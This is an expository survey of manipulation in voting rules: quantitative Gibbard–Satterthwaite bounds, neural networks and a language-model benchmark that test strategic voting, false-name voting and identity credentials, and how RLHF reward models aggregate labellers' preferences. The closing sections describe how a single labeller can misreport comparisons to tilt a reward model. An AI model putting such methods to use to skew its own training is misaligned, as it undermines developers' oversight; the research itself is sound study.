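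Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that, with three options, a random voter who replaces her ballot with a random one gains with a probability of at least a constant times ε⁶/n, or ε²/n if the rule is neutral. Computational hardness doesn't protect against manipulation in this case, because a voter has only six ballots to try.

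Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, extended the result to four or more options for neutral rules. They proved that the share of profiles at which some voter can gain by lying is at least ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰). The restriction to neutral rules was a serious gap, since an anonymous rule that always picks one winner often can't be neutral as well. Mossel and Rácz (2018), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, closed it. For any rule with at least three options, they showed that the share is at least

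ε¹⁵ / (10³⁹ n⁶⁷ m¹⁶⁶).

This bound is polynomial in ε, 1/n and 1/m, so it shrinks much more slowly than an exponential as n and m grow. The lies it counts are also easy to find, because each rearranges at most four neighbouring options on one ballot. With 1,000 voters and twenty options, a computer can check every such rearrangement for every voter in about 408,000 trials. So no rule that stays well away from the non-manipulable ones can meet the cryptographic standard of making lies hard to find at all but an exponentially small share of profiles.

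But the bound can't show that manipulation is common. For 1,000 voters and five options, it is less than 1 in 10³⁵⁶, even with ε = 1. With three options and up to about 370 voters, the original Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem gives a better guarantee, because it ensures that at least one profile is manipulable. Mossel and Rácz write that their bound isn't tight and that they didn't try to optimise it. The true share of manipulable profiles could be far higher, but these theorems don't establish how much higher.

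Hardness may still offer some defence against manipulation. Friedgut and colleagues point out that real preferences are not uniformly random, and that perhaps only a few voters can find a useful lie. But preferences that are not uniformly random don't obviously make manipulation harder. According to Brandt and colleagues, single-peaked preferences often make manipulation easier to compute, though not always.

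### Training neural networks to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) measured how hard manipulation is by whether a neural network could learn to do it. They trained more than 100,000 networks of 26 sizes to manipulate eight voting methods, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six options.

Each network played one voter, while all the others voted honestly. It received the voter's utility for every option and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

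- the number of first places each option had
- the order of the options by first places
- which option won each head-to-head vote
- the margins of those votes
- the order of the margins by size
- the winner if everyone voted honestly

The network then output one of the m! possible rankings, and could always output an honest one. During training, the researchers rewarded the rankings that would have been best given the full profile, which the network never received.

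They generated the elections in three ways. In the first, every voter valued each option at random. In the second, voters and options were points on a plane, and voters preferred nearer options. In the third, all the ballots were noisy copies of one ranking.

Holliday and colleagues measured success as the voter's gain in expected utility over an honest ballot, divided by the difference in utility between her best and worst options. If she values three options at 10, 6 and 2, and her lie makes the second win instead of the third, the gain is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.5. A lie that backfires counts as a negative gain. They averaged this over about 36,000 elections for a typical network and compared it with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot. The table lists the methods roughly from most to least manipulable.

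| Method | How it chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | points for every option ranked lower | large gains, even for small networks |
| Plurality | most first places | large gains |
| Black | the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | large gains, apparently because of Borda |
| Nanson | repeatedly drops options with below-average Borda scores | gains in two of the three kinds of election |
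| Stable Voting | narrows down the Split Cycle winners | small gains with 11 voters, larger with 10 |
| Instant runoff | repeatedly drops the option with fewest first places | small gains, though an ideal manipulator does well |
| Minimax | smallest worst head-to-head defeat | among the smallest gains |
| Split Cycle | ignores the weakest majority in each cycle | among the smallest gains |

Nanson's method is NP-hard to manipulate, yet networks learned to gain by lying under it. Minimax resisted them better, although the greedy method of 1989 easily finds such lies under minimax when the other ballots are known. So a rule's worst-case hardness did not reliably predict how well it resisted these networks. Resistance seems to have depended more on how often a lie helps the voter and how much the voter must know about the other ballots to find one.

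Large networks could profit against all eight methods knowing only which option won each head-to-head vote, except in the elections on a plane, where no network learned to profit against Minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle. First-place counts helped against plurality but were almost useless against the other methods with six options. Knowing only the honest winner let a network achieve 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain against instant runoff, but brought a loss or almost no gain against Minimax and Split Cycle.

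With more options, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks fell further behind it. Long ballots may still be open to manipulation. The experiment stopped at six options because the networks had to choose from a list of every possible ranking, and that list soon becomes too long. Other kinds of networks might also have learned more. The results therefore show that some rules are easy to manipulate, but not that the others are safe.

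*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test for language models, with 600 elections that each have five voters and three to five options. The model receives all the other ballots, and a program checks its answer against every possible ballot. In half of the elections, the model can get a better result by lying. The paper reports baselines but no results for any model. In the elections where lying could help, a randomly chosen ballot improved the result 22% of the time. The rate was 12.8% under Borda and 29.9% under instant runoff, so at this size the NP-hard rule was easier to manipulate by guessing.

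A designer can try to keep voters from knowing each other's preferences by hiding the ballots until voting closes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) says that such ignorance may reduce the incentive to lie, but warns that it usually can't be guaranteed. Members of a committee often know each other's views before anyone votes.

### One ballot among many

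Large electorates offer a second hope of protection, one that doesn't depend on voters' ignorance. Lying benefits a voter only if their ballot changes the outcome, which is rare in a large electorate.

Suppose two options are in the lead, and each of 100 other voters chooses between them by tossing a coin. The chance of an exact tie, which one more voter could break, is about 8%. With 10,000 voters it is 0.8%, and with a million it is 0.08%. The chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n because the likely results spread over a range of about √n votes, and only one of them is a tie. If the electorate leans slightly to one side, the chance shrinks much faster. When each of 10,000 voters has a 52% chance of backing the first option, the chance of a tie is about one in 376,000.

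The same rate applies to lying under plurality. Friedgut and colleagues note that if all profiles are equally likely, any particular voter can manipulate plurality in no more than about a 1/√n share of profiles.

### Strategyproofness in the large

Azevedo and Budish (2017), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turned the idea of vanishing influence into a formal standard for anonymous rules. A rule is strategyproof in the large if honest reporting is nearly optimal for each participant once n is large enough, meaning that for any positive amount, however small, the average gain from lying is below that amount in every sufficiently large group. The average assumes that the others' reports are drawn independently from one distribution that gives every possible report a positive probability. The condition must hold for every such distribution, so participants don't need to guess which one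 is right.

Strict strategyproofness also excludes rules under which lying helps only at rare, finely balanced preference profiles. The weaker standard permits those rules but still excludes ones under which lying keeps helping however large the group is. For example, under the Boston mechanism for assigning school places, each school first admits the students who ranked it first. If a student ranks a popular school first and fails to get in, her second choice may already be full. She therefore has a reason to lie if she knows which schools are popular, even in a city with 100,000 students.

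In a large auction where all winners pay the same market price, a single bidder hardly affects the price and has little reason to bid dishonestly. But if winners pay their own bids, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. Azevedo and Budish found that the procedures with well-documented problems of harmful misreporting all failed even their weaker standard, which suggests that the standard identifies the failures that matter in large markets. The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania has since replaced a course-allocation system that students could game with one that meets the standard. Wharton told the 1,600 students in its manual that "you cannot influence the clearing price".

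Common voting rules such as plurality also meet the standard, but this is much less reassuring. A voter's average gain from lying can't be larger than the chance of changing the winner multiplied by what the voter has at stake, and that chance shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. For the same reason, voters gain almost nothing by being honest. Someone who lies in a national election risks practically nothing, whereas a student who lies about her courses may end up with a worse timetable.

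Someone who decides to vote has to compare ballots in the rare cases where hers would change the result. If her favourite is far behind under plurality, those cases are almost certainly close races between the two leaders, so she does better to vote for whichever of them she prefers. A larger electorate makes such cases rarer but doesn't change which ballot is better in them.

### Coalitions of about √n voters

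Voters who act together have much more influence. Suppose 10,000 people each toss a coin to choose between the two leading options. The margin will typically be around 100 votes. A group of 10 more voters could decide the result about 8% of the time, a group of 100 about 68% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost always.

Xia and Conitzer proved in 2008 that, for a very large class of rules, the threshold size for a manipulating coalition is √n, where n is the number of voters. The theorem, as Brandt and colleagues summarise it, requires some assumptions about how the votes are distributed. The coalition's chance of being able to manipulate goes to zero if its size grows more slowly than √n by some fixed power of n, and to one if it grows faster. A tiny share of a large electorate can therefore be powerful, since √n is 10% of a hundred voters but only 0.1% of a million.

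The threshold applies only when the race is close to even. If the electorate splits 52 to 48, the expected margin is 400 votes among 10,000 voters and 40,000 among a million, so a coalition needs a fixed share of the voters to change the result. Real elections often have a clear leader, and a large electorate then protects the result against small coalitions.

Large coalitions can act together without planning in secret. Thousands of like-minded voters can learn from a published poll that their favourite has no chance, and many will then switch to the same second choice. Each voter has almost no influence alone, but together they can change the result, and no rule about communication between voters would stop them.

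### Evidence from elections

Eggers and Nowacki (2024), in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, used preferences from 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents to estimate how much real voters could gain by lying. For each respondent, they calculated the expected benefit of the best ballot over an honest one, allowing for uncertainty about the result and for strategic voting by others.

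When voters could predict the result fairly precisely and few others voted strategically, the average gain from strategic voting was about five times higher under plurality than under instant runoff. The gap widened when voters knew less or when more of them voted strategically. One would expect this because under instant runoff, a voter whose favourite is eliminated still has her vote counted for her second choice.

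When voters had precise predictions and everyone else voted honestly, on average more voters could benefit from lying under instant runoff than under plurality, although each gained less. *The probability of casting a pivotal vote in an instant runoff voting election* also found in simulations that a voter's chance of casting a decisive ballot is similar under the two rules. These findings are compatible because a voter may be decisive about as often under instant runoff as under plurality, but her honest ballot is more likely to be the best one to cast.

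The 2022 Alaska special election shows how a group of voters could manipulate instant runoff even in a large electorate. Begich, the Condorcet winner, was eliminated first, and Peltola then beat Palin. If enough of Palin's supporters who preferred Begich to Peltola had ranked him first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have beaten Peltola, a result those voters would have preferred. No single voter could have brought this about, so the size of the electorate protected the result against individuals, but it would not have protected it against a well-publicised poll and a campaign to switch.

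### Small groups and close races

Many decision aids serve groups in which a single ballot often matters. If each member of a committee of eleven chooses between two leading options by coin toss, the other ten split evenly about 25% of the time, and the remaining ballot decides the result. Such a committee also usually has few options and knows its members' views, so computational hardness and ignorance of others' preferences offer little protection against manipulation. The neural networks learned to manipulate in groups of this kind.

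A close race, like the Oakland school board election with its 46-vote margin, can make a larger electorate almost as vulnerable as a small one. A good poll can show beforehand that a race might be this close, though nobody can be certain that it will be. Organising a few dozen people is most worthwhile when a poll shows this.

All these estimates also assume that each ballot comes from a different person. Someone who can vote under fifty names has the power of a coalition of fifty without persuading anyone else to join.

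## Equal votes when identities cannot be checked

Anyone could vote by phone or online in a worldwide poll to name the New Seven Wonders of the World, and online voters needed only an email address. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, note that voters could also buy extra votes, although using a second email address was much cheaper. Some of the vote totals were implausibly large.

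Anonymity makes this kind of cheating easy. An anonymous rule uses only the number of ballots of each kind, so it treats ten ballots from one person exactly like ten ballots from ten people. Rules that give voters no reason to lie can still give them a reason to vote twice:

- Under majority rule, if two people want b and one wants a, the supporter of a can win by 3 to 2 by voting under two extra names.
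- Under random dictatorship, one of ten voters can raise their chance of being drawn from 1/10 to 10/19 by casting ten ballots.
- The committee whose members wanted to spend 10, 20, 30, 70 and 90% of a grant on repairs chose the median, 30%. If the member who wants 10% votes three times, the median falls to 20%.

### Voting twice and staying away

To study double voting, we need rules that give an outcome for every possible group of voters, because names can now appear and disappear. Three axioms then matter:

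- Weak false-name-proofness means that no voter ever gains by casting extra copies of their own honest ballot under other names.
- Strong false-name-proofness means that no voter ever gains by adding any extra ballots to their honest one, whether copies or not.
- Participation means that no voter ever gains by staying away.

Most authors use "false-name-proofness" for the strong form. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) focuses on the weak form, which covers someone who votes for the same option repeatedly by refreshing a web page.

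The two forms are different. Suppose a rule discards duplicate ballots, applies the Borda count to the rest and breaks ties alphabetically. Copying a ballot then has no effect, but adding a different one can. If Ana ranks bac and the only other ballot is abc, a and b tie on 3 points and a wins the tie-break. If Ana also submits bca, her favourite, b, wins by 5 points to 3.

Instant runoff violates participation. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams discovered this in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) gives a real example. By its count, which differs slightly from Fox and Bruyns's, Begich was eliminated with 53,810 first places to Palin's 58,973, which let Peltola win. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had stayed at home, Palin would have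 been eliminated instead, with 52,973 first places, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 81,859 to 79,451. These 6,000 people got their last choice instead of their second because they voted.

Although the axiom concerns a single voter, it also applies to this example. If the 6,000 voters leave one at a time, at some point one voter's departure changes the winner from Peltola to Begich, and that voter gains by leaving.

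The Borda rule with a fixed tie-break satisfies participation because a new ballot gives more points to the options its voter ranks higher, so no option can overtake one that the voter prefers to it. Some rules that always elect the Condorcet winner fail participation even in small groups. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) prove that with four or more options, Kemeny fails from four voters upwards, however it breaks ties. For four options, a computer constructed a rule that satisfies participation and always elects the Condorcet winner with up to 11 voters, the largest number for which such a rule exists.

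### Why extra copies must have no effect

Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that a resolute rule satisfying participation and weak false-name-proofness must be anonymous. They assume that voters rank the options without ties and that unused names are always available.

The first step shows that adding a copy of a ballot never changes the winner. Suppose x wins when Ana votes, and y wins after a newcomer, Cy, adds an identical ballot. False-name-proofness implies that Ana likes x at least as much as y, since otherwise she would gain by inventing Cy. Participation implies that Cy likes y at least as much as x, since otherwise he would gain by staying away. Ana and Cy have the same ranking without ties, so x and y must be the same option.

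Next, Cy can take Ana's place without changing the winner. Adding Cy's copy of Ana's ballot doesn't change the winner, by the first step. Removing Ana's ballot then doesn't change the winner either, because putting it back would only add a copy of Cy's.

Finally, suppose Ana and Ben want to swap ballots. Cy takes over Ana's ballot and another newcomer, Dee, takes over Ben's. Ana and Ben have now left, so Ben can return and take over Ana's old ballot from Cy, and Ana can take over Ben's from Dee. The winner stays the same after each step. Since every rearrangement of the ballots is a series of such swaps, the rule is anonymous.

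Neither axiom is enough alone. A rule that follows one named public figure whenever that person votes, and otherwise keeps the status quo, satisfies participation. But it isn't anonymous, and when the public figure is absent, anyone could gain by opening an account in their name. If the rule instead elects the public figure's least favourite option, nobody gains by impersonating them, but the public figure does better by not voting.

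The rule can no longer be neutral, because it must work for electorates of every size. When there are as many voters as options, the divisor condition excludes every anonymous, neutral and resolute rule.

If extra copies of a ranking never affect the result, we can delete all duplicates, and the result depends only on which rankings appear. The rule then can't take account of how many people hold each view. For example, if 999 voters rank bac and one ranks abc, the Borda count without duplicates gives a tie between a and b. Candidate a wins the tie-break, and would also win if the numbers were reversed.

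Strong false-name-proofness is even more restrictive. Suppose Ana considers casting a dishonest ballot instead of her honest one. Strong false-name-proofness makes casting only the honest ballot at least as good for her as casting both, and participation makes casting both at least as good as casting only the dishonest one. She therefore can't gain by lying, so the rule is strategyproof. Since the rule is also anonymous, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that at most two options can ever win.

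With three or more options, a rule can be strongly false-name-proof without being constant, that is, without ignoring every ballot. One such rule fixes two options, *a* and *b*, in advance and elects *a* unless every voter prefers *b*. A voter who prefers *a* can secure it with one ballot, and a voter who prefers *b* cannot cancel someone else's objection to *b* by casting extra ballots. Bonifacio and Fioravanti therefore go slightly too far when they write that only constant rules have this property.

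### Conitzer's theorem for lotteries

A lottery rule can easily be anonymous and neutral, but *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that only one family of such rules also satisfies participation and strong false-name-proofness. With some fixed probability, a rule in this family ignores the ballots and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random. If all voters prefer the same one, that option wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin decides between the two.

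If 999 of 1,000 voters prefer a to b and the rule draws that pair, a and b are equally likely to win. In the nine-voter profile, the voters disagree about every pair, so a, b and c each win with probability 1/3, as if nobody had voted. If there are twenty options and everyone ranks the same one first, that option wins at most 10% of the time, because it can win only if the rule draws it.

When there are two options and both have supporters, a rule that meets these requirements can't favor the one with more votes. Suppose one supporter of *a* casts a second ballot. By false-name-proofness, this can't raise *a*'s chance of winning, and by participation, it can't lower it. The chance is therefore the same at 999 to 1 as at 1 to 1, where neutrality requires it to be one half.

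### One vote is enough, or everyone must agree

Less drastic rules are possible if voters' preferences are separable. Suppose a club is choosing which books to buy and can buy any number of them. A member's preferences are separable if adding a book to any set improves the set exactly when the member would rather have that book than nothing. If all members have such preferences, the club can buy every book that at least one member votes for, or only those that everyone votes for. It can also use one rule for some books and the other for the rest.

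Extra ballots don't help here. If one vote is enough, a supporter gets the book with an honest ballot, and an opponent can't remove it. If the vote must be unanimous, an opponent can block the book with an honest ballot, and a supporter can't outvote an opponent. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 theorem by Fioravanti and Jordi Massó showing that these are the only false-name-proof and strategyproof rules under which every set of books can win.

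Such rules give one account as much power as fifty, so extra accounts gain a voter nothing. But they also let one vandal fill the library with unwanted books, if a single vote is enough to buy a book, or block every purchase, if a single vote is enough to stop one. The first version suits a shared reading list, where unwanted entries do little harm. The second suits decisions that need everyone's consent, such as publishing members' private letters.

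The guarantee also depends on separability. Bonifacio and Fioravanti imagine a hiring committee member who would gladly hire either Borda or Condorcet but fears that hiring both would cause chaos. Suppose she ranks Borda alone first, Condorcet alone second, nobody third and both last. If one vote is enough to hire a candidate and a colleague has voted for Condorcet, her vote for Borda would get both hired, so she does better by not voting. When voters may have any preferences over sets of candidates, no rule satisfies both participation and weak false-name-proofness if it also treats the candidates symmetrically, uses only each voter's favourite set and allows every set to win.

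A similar fix works for single-peaked preferences. The ordinary median is not false-name-proof, but adding n − 1 phantom ballots, where n is the number of ballots cast, makes it strongly false-name-proof if all the phantoms are at the same point. With the phantoms at 50%, for example, the committee spends less than 50% on repairs only if everyone wants less. The highest of their figures then wins, and repeating a lower one can't change that. However, this rule again lets one dissenter keep the status quo.

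### When extra votes cost something

Creating a false account usually takes some effort. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, study elections between two options in which each voter's first ballot is free and every further ballot costs c. They measure c as a share of what winning is worth to the voter, so c = 0.15 means an extra ballot costs 15% of that value.

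Majority rule is not false-name-proof because one extra vote at a tie raises an option's chance of winning from 50% to 100%. Wagman and Conitzer's rule makes this increase gradual. If both options have supporters, the leading option wins with probability ½ + c × (its lead), up to a maximum of 1, where c is the cost of casting an extra vote. An extra vote therefore never raises the chance by more than it costs. No neutral rule that satisfies participation can follow the majority more closely and still be false-name-proof, because the chance must be one half at a tie and can rise by at most c per vote.

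Groups can still cheat by adding votes together. If c = 0.15 and the vote is tied 2 to 2, the two supporters of *a* can each add one vote. This raises *a*'s chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. To prevent this, the rule must respond even less to each vote. The table shows the chance that *a* wins under several rules.

| Votes for a and b | Majority rule | Safe against one person | Safe against groups | Safe if extra votes are free |
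|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 100% | 65% | 57.5% | 50% |
| 4 to 2 | 100% | 80% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 5 to 2 | 100% | 95% | about 66% | 50% |
| 5 to 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In large electorates, the rule that is safe against one person nearly always elects the majority's choice. If c = 0.01, it uses chance only when the lead is below 50 votes. When each voter chooses by coin toss, a lead that small occurs about 38% of the time with 10,000 voters but only about 4% with a million. The rule that is safe against groups doesn't improve as the electorate grows. With c = 0.1, a two-thirds majority gets its choice only about 57% of the time, however many people vote.

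The difficulty for a designer is choosing c. Having to spend five minutes creating an extra account may deter someone who cares slightly about the result but not a company with a contract at stake, and the guarantee holds only if c is no higher than any voter's cost relative to their stakes. A small cost also does little to protect rules designed without it. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which a participant's expected share of a reward of 10 is proportional to the number of names they use, and each name costs 0.1. Against three other names, a participant nets 2.4 with one name and 3.8 with two, and does best with 14. Random dictatorship has the same weakness, since a voter's chance of being drawn is also proportional to the number of ballots they cast.

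### Tolerating a limited number of false votes

Another approach accepts that some ballots are false and makes change harder. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) adds virtual votes for the status quo to seek two guarantees. The first, safety, is that a proposal passes only if most genuine voters, including those who stayed at home, support it. The second, liveness, is that the genuine voters who turn up can pass a proposal if they all agree, even if every false voter opposes it.

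Let σ be the share of the whole list who are false voters, and μ the share who are genuine voters but don't vote. Both guarantees are possible exactly when 3σ + 2μ < 1. Suppose a list of 100 names has 10 false voters and 30 genuine voters who don't vote, so 3σ + 2μ = 0.9. If the organiser adds 45 virtual votes for the status quo, a proposal needs at least 58 of the 70 ballots to pass. At least 48 of those 58 must be genuine, which is a majority of the 90 genuine voters. If all 60 genuine voters who vote support the proposal, they can pass it without any votes from false voters.

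Low turnout makes this very hard. Meir and colleagues mention a participatory budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people voted. If at least half of the people on the list don't vote, no rule can offer both guarantees, even without any false voters, because all the nonvoters might have opposed the proposal.

The condition is much easier to meet if non-voters have the same views on average as voters. It then becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that fewer than a third of the ballots cast can be false. But that similarity is a strong assumption for an online poll, where people with strong views are more likely to take part.

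### Checking who is voting

All of these rules give up much of what makes voting useful, so the alternative is to make sure each person votes only once. Conitzer and Yokoo review the obvious methods. Asking for an official identity number works, but many people refuse to give one to a website. Limiting the number of accounts per internet address is unfair to people who share a connection. CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers, don't stop people from opening several accounts by hand, and software can now solve many of them.

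The organiser doesn't have to check everyone. Suppose a leads b by 600 votes to 400. The organiser can ask 401 of a's supporters to identify themselves and declare a the winner if they are all different people. If some don't respond, the organiser deletes their ballots and starts again with the rest. A person with several accounts can answer for only one of them, so the extra accounts give no advantage. But the method also deletes the ballots of honest people who don't respond because they value their privacy.

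An organiser can also use a social network to look for false accounts. A cheat can link fifty false accounts to each other, but strangers are unlikely to accept them as friends, so often only the cheat's own account connects them to everyone else. The organiser can exclude groups of accounts that are connected to trusted accounts only through a single account, but this also excludes some real people with few friends. If several cheats cooperate, the organiser has to exclude groups connected through several accounts too, and more real people lose their votes.

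### Credentials that keep the ballot secret

Checking identities can endanger the secret ballot, because whoever checks a voter's name may learn how that person voted. Credential schemes avoid this by separating registration from voting. A registrar confirms that the applicant is eligible and hasn't registered before. The applicant then presents a disguised random number, which the registrar signs without being able to read it. This is called a blind signature, and it works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Later, the voter removes the disguise and submits the signed number with a ballot but no name. The organiser accepts each number only once, and the registrar can't tell which voter a number belongs to.

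Other schemes use a zero-knowledge proof, which lets voters show that they hold the secret key of someone on the register without revealing whose it is. The software also combines the key with the poll's name to produce a tag. Two ballots from the same key in one poll carry the same tag, so the organiser can reject the second. Tags from different polls look unrelated, so nobody can follow a voter from one poll to the next.

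Proof-of-personhood schemes are meant to work without names, even at registration. They only need to establish that each applicant is a living person who hasn't applied before. Some scan the iris, and some rely on existing members to vouch for new ones. Others hold gatherings in many places at the same time, since nobody can attend two at once.

The cryptography limits each credential to one ballot, but it can't stop a person from controlling several credentials. A dishonest registrar can issue credentials to people who don't exist. Voters can also sell theirs, and secrecy makes the sale hard to detect because the buyer's ballots look like anyone else's. People who lose their keys need replacements, so cheats can falsely report a loss to get a second credential unless the registrar can cancel the first. Requiring documents or a body scan excludes people who can't or won't provide them.

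Biometric checks also become harder as the register grows, because the registrar has to compare each applicant with everyone already on it. Suppose a scanner wrongly matches one in a million pairs of different people. An applicant then has about a 0.1% chance of a false match on a register of a thousand people, and about a 63% chance on a register of a million. A stricter standard for matches reduces false matches but lets more people register twice.

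An imperfect register can still be good enough if the voting rule allows for its errors. If genuine voters who stay away have the same views on average as those who vote, Meir and colleagues' method requires a proposal to get just over 51% of the ballots when at most 2% are false, and just over 60% when up to 20% are false. The organiser can estimate the share of false voters, and so choose the threshold, by thoroughly checking a random sample of registrations, although this won't reveal credentials that real people have sold.

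## AI systems trained on many people's judgements

Developers of AI systems combine the preferences of many labellers, people who compare a system's answers. The labellers are the voters and the answers are the options, but the voting rule is often implicit in the mathematics of the training method. An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that some of these methods apply the Borda rule, even when their designers meant to take no position on how to combine preferences. There can be very many labellers, and a language model can give a practically unlimited number of answers to a question.

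### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model produces two answers to the same question, and a labeller picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers fit a reward model, a program that gives every answer a score. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the usual Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the share of labellers who prefer y to z is

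σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The model predicts an even split between two answers with equal scores, and a split of 73 to 27 in favour of an answer that scores 1 higher than the other. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the labellers' actual choices most likely. The developers then train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

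*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when labellers disagree. In an idealised case, where every labeller compares every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score, its scores rank them exactly as the Borda rule does.

To prove this, let P(y, z) be the share of labellers who prefer y to z. The fitted scores minimise the sum of −P(y, z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all ordered pairs. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero, which gives

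Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y, z),

where both sums run over all answers z other than y. The right side is y's Borda score divided by the number of labellers, since each labeller gives y one point for every answer ranked below it. Now add ½ to both sides. On the left, this stands for comparing y with itself, because σ(0) = ½. The left side is then f(r(y)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all answers z. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

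Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on rating tournament players, and several people later rediscovered it. Halpern and colleagues credit Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues with restating the theorem for human feedback.

For the nine-voter profile (four ballots abc, three bca and two cba), the fitted scores are about 0.62 for b, 0 for a and −0.15 for c, which matches the Borda order. The scores also predict that 54% of voters prefer a to c, although five of the nine prefer c. Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting, a step that looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts head-to-head wins and gives the ranking b, c, a.

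The later training can greatly magnify small differences in score. In the idealised case, an answer's final probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and a larger β means a weaker penalty for change. If a and b were equally likely at first and β is 10, the trained model gives b nearly 480 times as often as a, although the voters prefer b by only 5 to 4.

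Developers can also train a model without scoring its answers. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model whose answers people prefer, on average, to those of any rival model. For one question with a fixed list of answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery, which voters can still manipulate.

### Counting judgements instead of people

Pooled training isn't anonymous, even though it ignores the labellers' names. Suppose nine labellers each judge 100 pairs and a tenth judges 900. The tenth supplies half the labels, so she has as much weight as the other nine together. If she swapped preferences with one of them, the scores would change.

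*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear preferences, which value an answer by a weighted sum of its features. It assumes that the system chooses between two answers with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, and that the questions in training are like those in use. Under these assumptions, pooled training gives each person exactly the same average benefit as a lottery would. For each question, the lottery draws a labeller in proportion to their share of the labels on that question and follows that person's judgement. Someone who labels most of the medical comparisons therefore has most of the influence over medical answers.

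Developers can restore equal weight by giving everyone the same number of comparisons from the same pool, or by giving less weight to each label from people who labelled more. To reweight labels, they need to know which ones came from the same person, so this kind of anonymity depends on keeping records of who gave each label. Neither method settles whether people should have equal weight when their stakes differ.

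Such records also reveal more about what people want. If each labeller judges only one pair, an even split could mean that nobody cares much or that two groups strongly disagree. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller are enough to tell such populations apart, under mild conditions.

### Scoring answers that nobody has compared

Nobody can rank every possible answer, so a reward model learns which features labellers seem to like and uses them to score answers that no labeller has seen. This makes the method workable on a large scale, but it can break even the most basic guarantees of preference aggregation.

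Take four answers to one question.

| Answer | Length | Politeness, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 words | 40 |
| B | 100 words | 41 |
| C | 200 words | 40 |
| D | 400 words | 90 |

Two labellers prefer longer answers and one prefers shorter ones, but all three prefer the more polite of two equally long answers. Answers A and B are equally long and B is more polite, so all three prefer B. Suppose the reward model scores an answer by multiplying its length and its politeness by one weight each and adding the results. The weights that best fit all the comparisons are about +0.47 per 100 words and −0.011 per point of politeness, so the model scores A higher than B.

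This happens because labellers split 2 to 1 whether the lengths differ by 100 words or 300. A length weight that suits the small gap predicts too large a majority for D. Since D is also by far the politest answer, a negative weight on politeness corrects the prediction. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a wide class of fitting methods can violate unanimity in this way, and later work extended the result to more complex reward models. The violation could not occur if each answer had its own free score, because the scores would then follow the Borda rule, which respects unanimous preferences.

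Adding a copy of an option can also change the Borda winner. A language model may phrase the same answer in twenty ways, so the scores depend partly on how many versions of each answer the developers happened to collect. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to define "close".

A few dozen comparisons may also be too few to learn what a person wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted linear preferences to each person's choices and tested them on comparisons they had held back. The predictions were right 88% of the time for kidney allocation, with 480 comparisons per person, and about 75% for language-model answers, with 57. For dilemmas about self-driving cars, with 69, accuracy was only 60%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

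### What one strategic labeller can do

Under Borda scoring, labellers can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favourite lower than they think it deserves, as Carla did. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that more careful methods have similar weaknesses, including one that estimates each labeller's preferences separately and then maximises the total value.

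The paper's simplest example has two labellers and two answers, scored on detail and warmth. Answer a scores ½ on each, while b scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. Labeller 1 values only detail and labeller 2 only warmth. If both are honest, a wins with a total value of 1 against ¾. If labeller 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, her reported value for a falls to 0. Then b wins by ¾ to ½, and she gets an answer she values at ¾ instead of ½.

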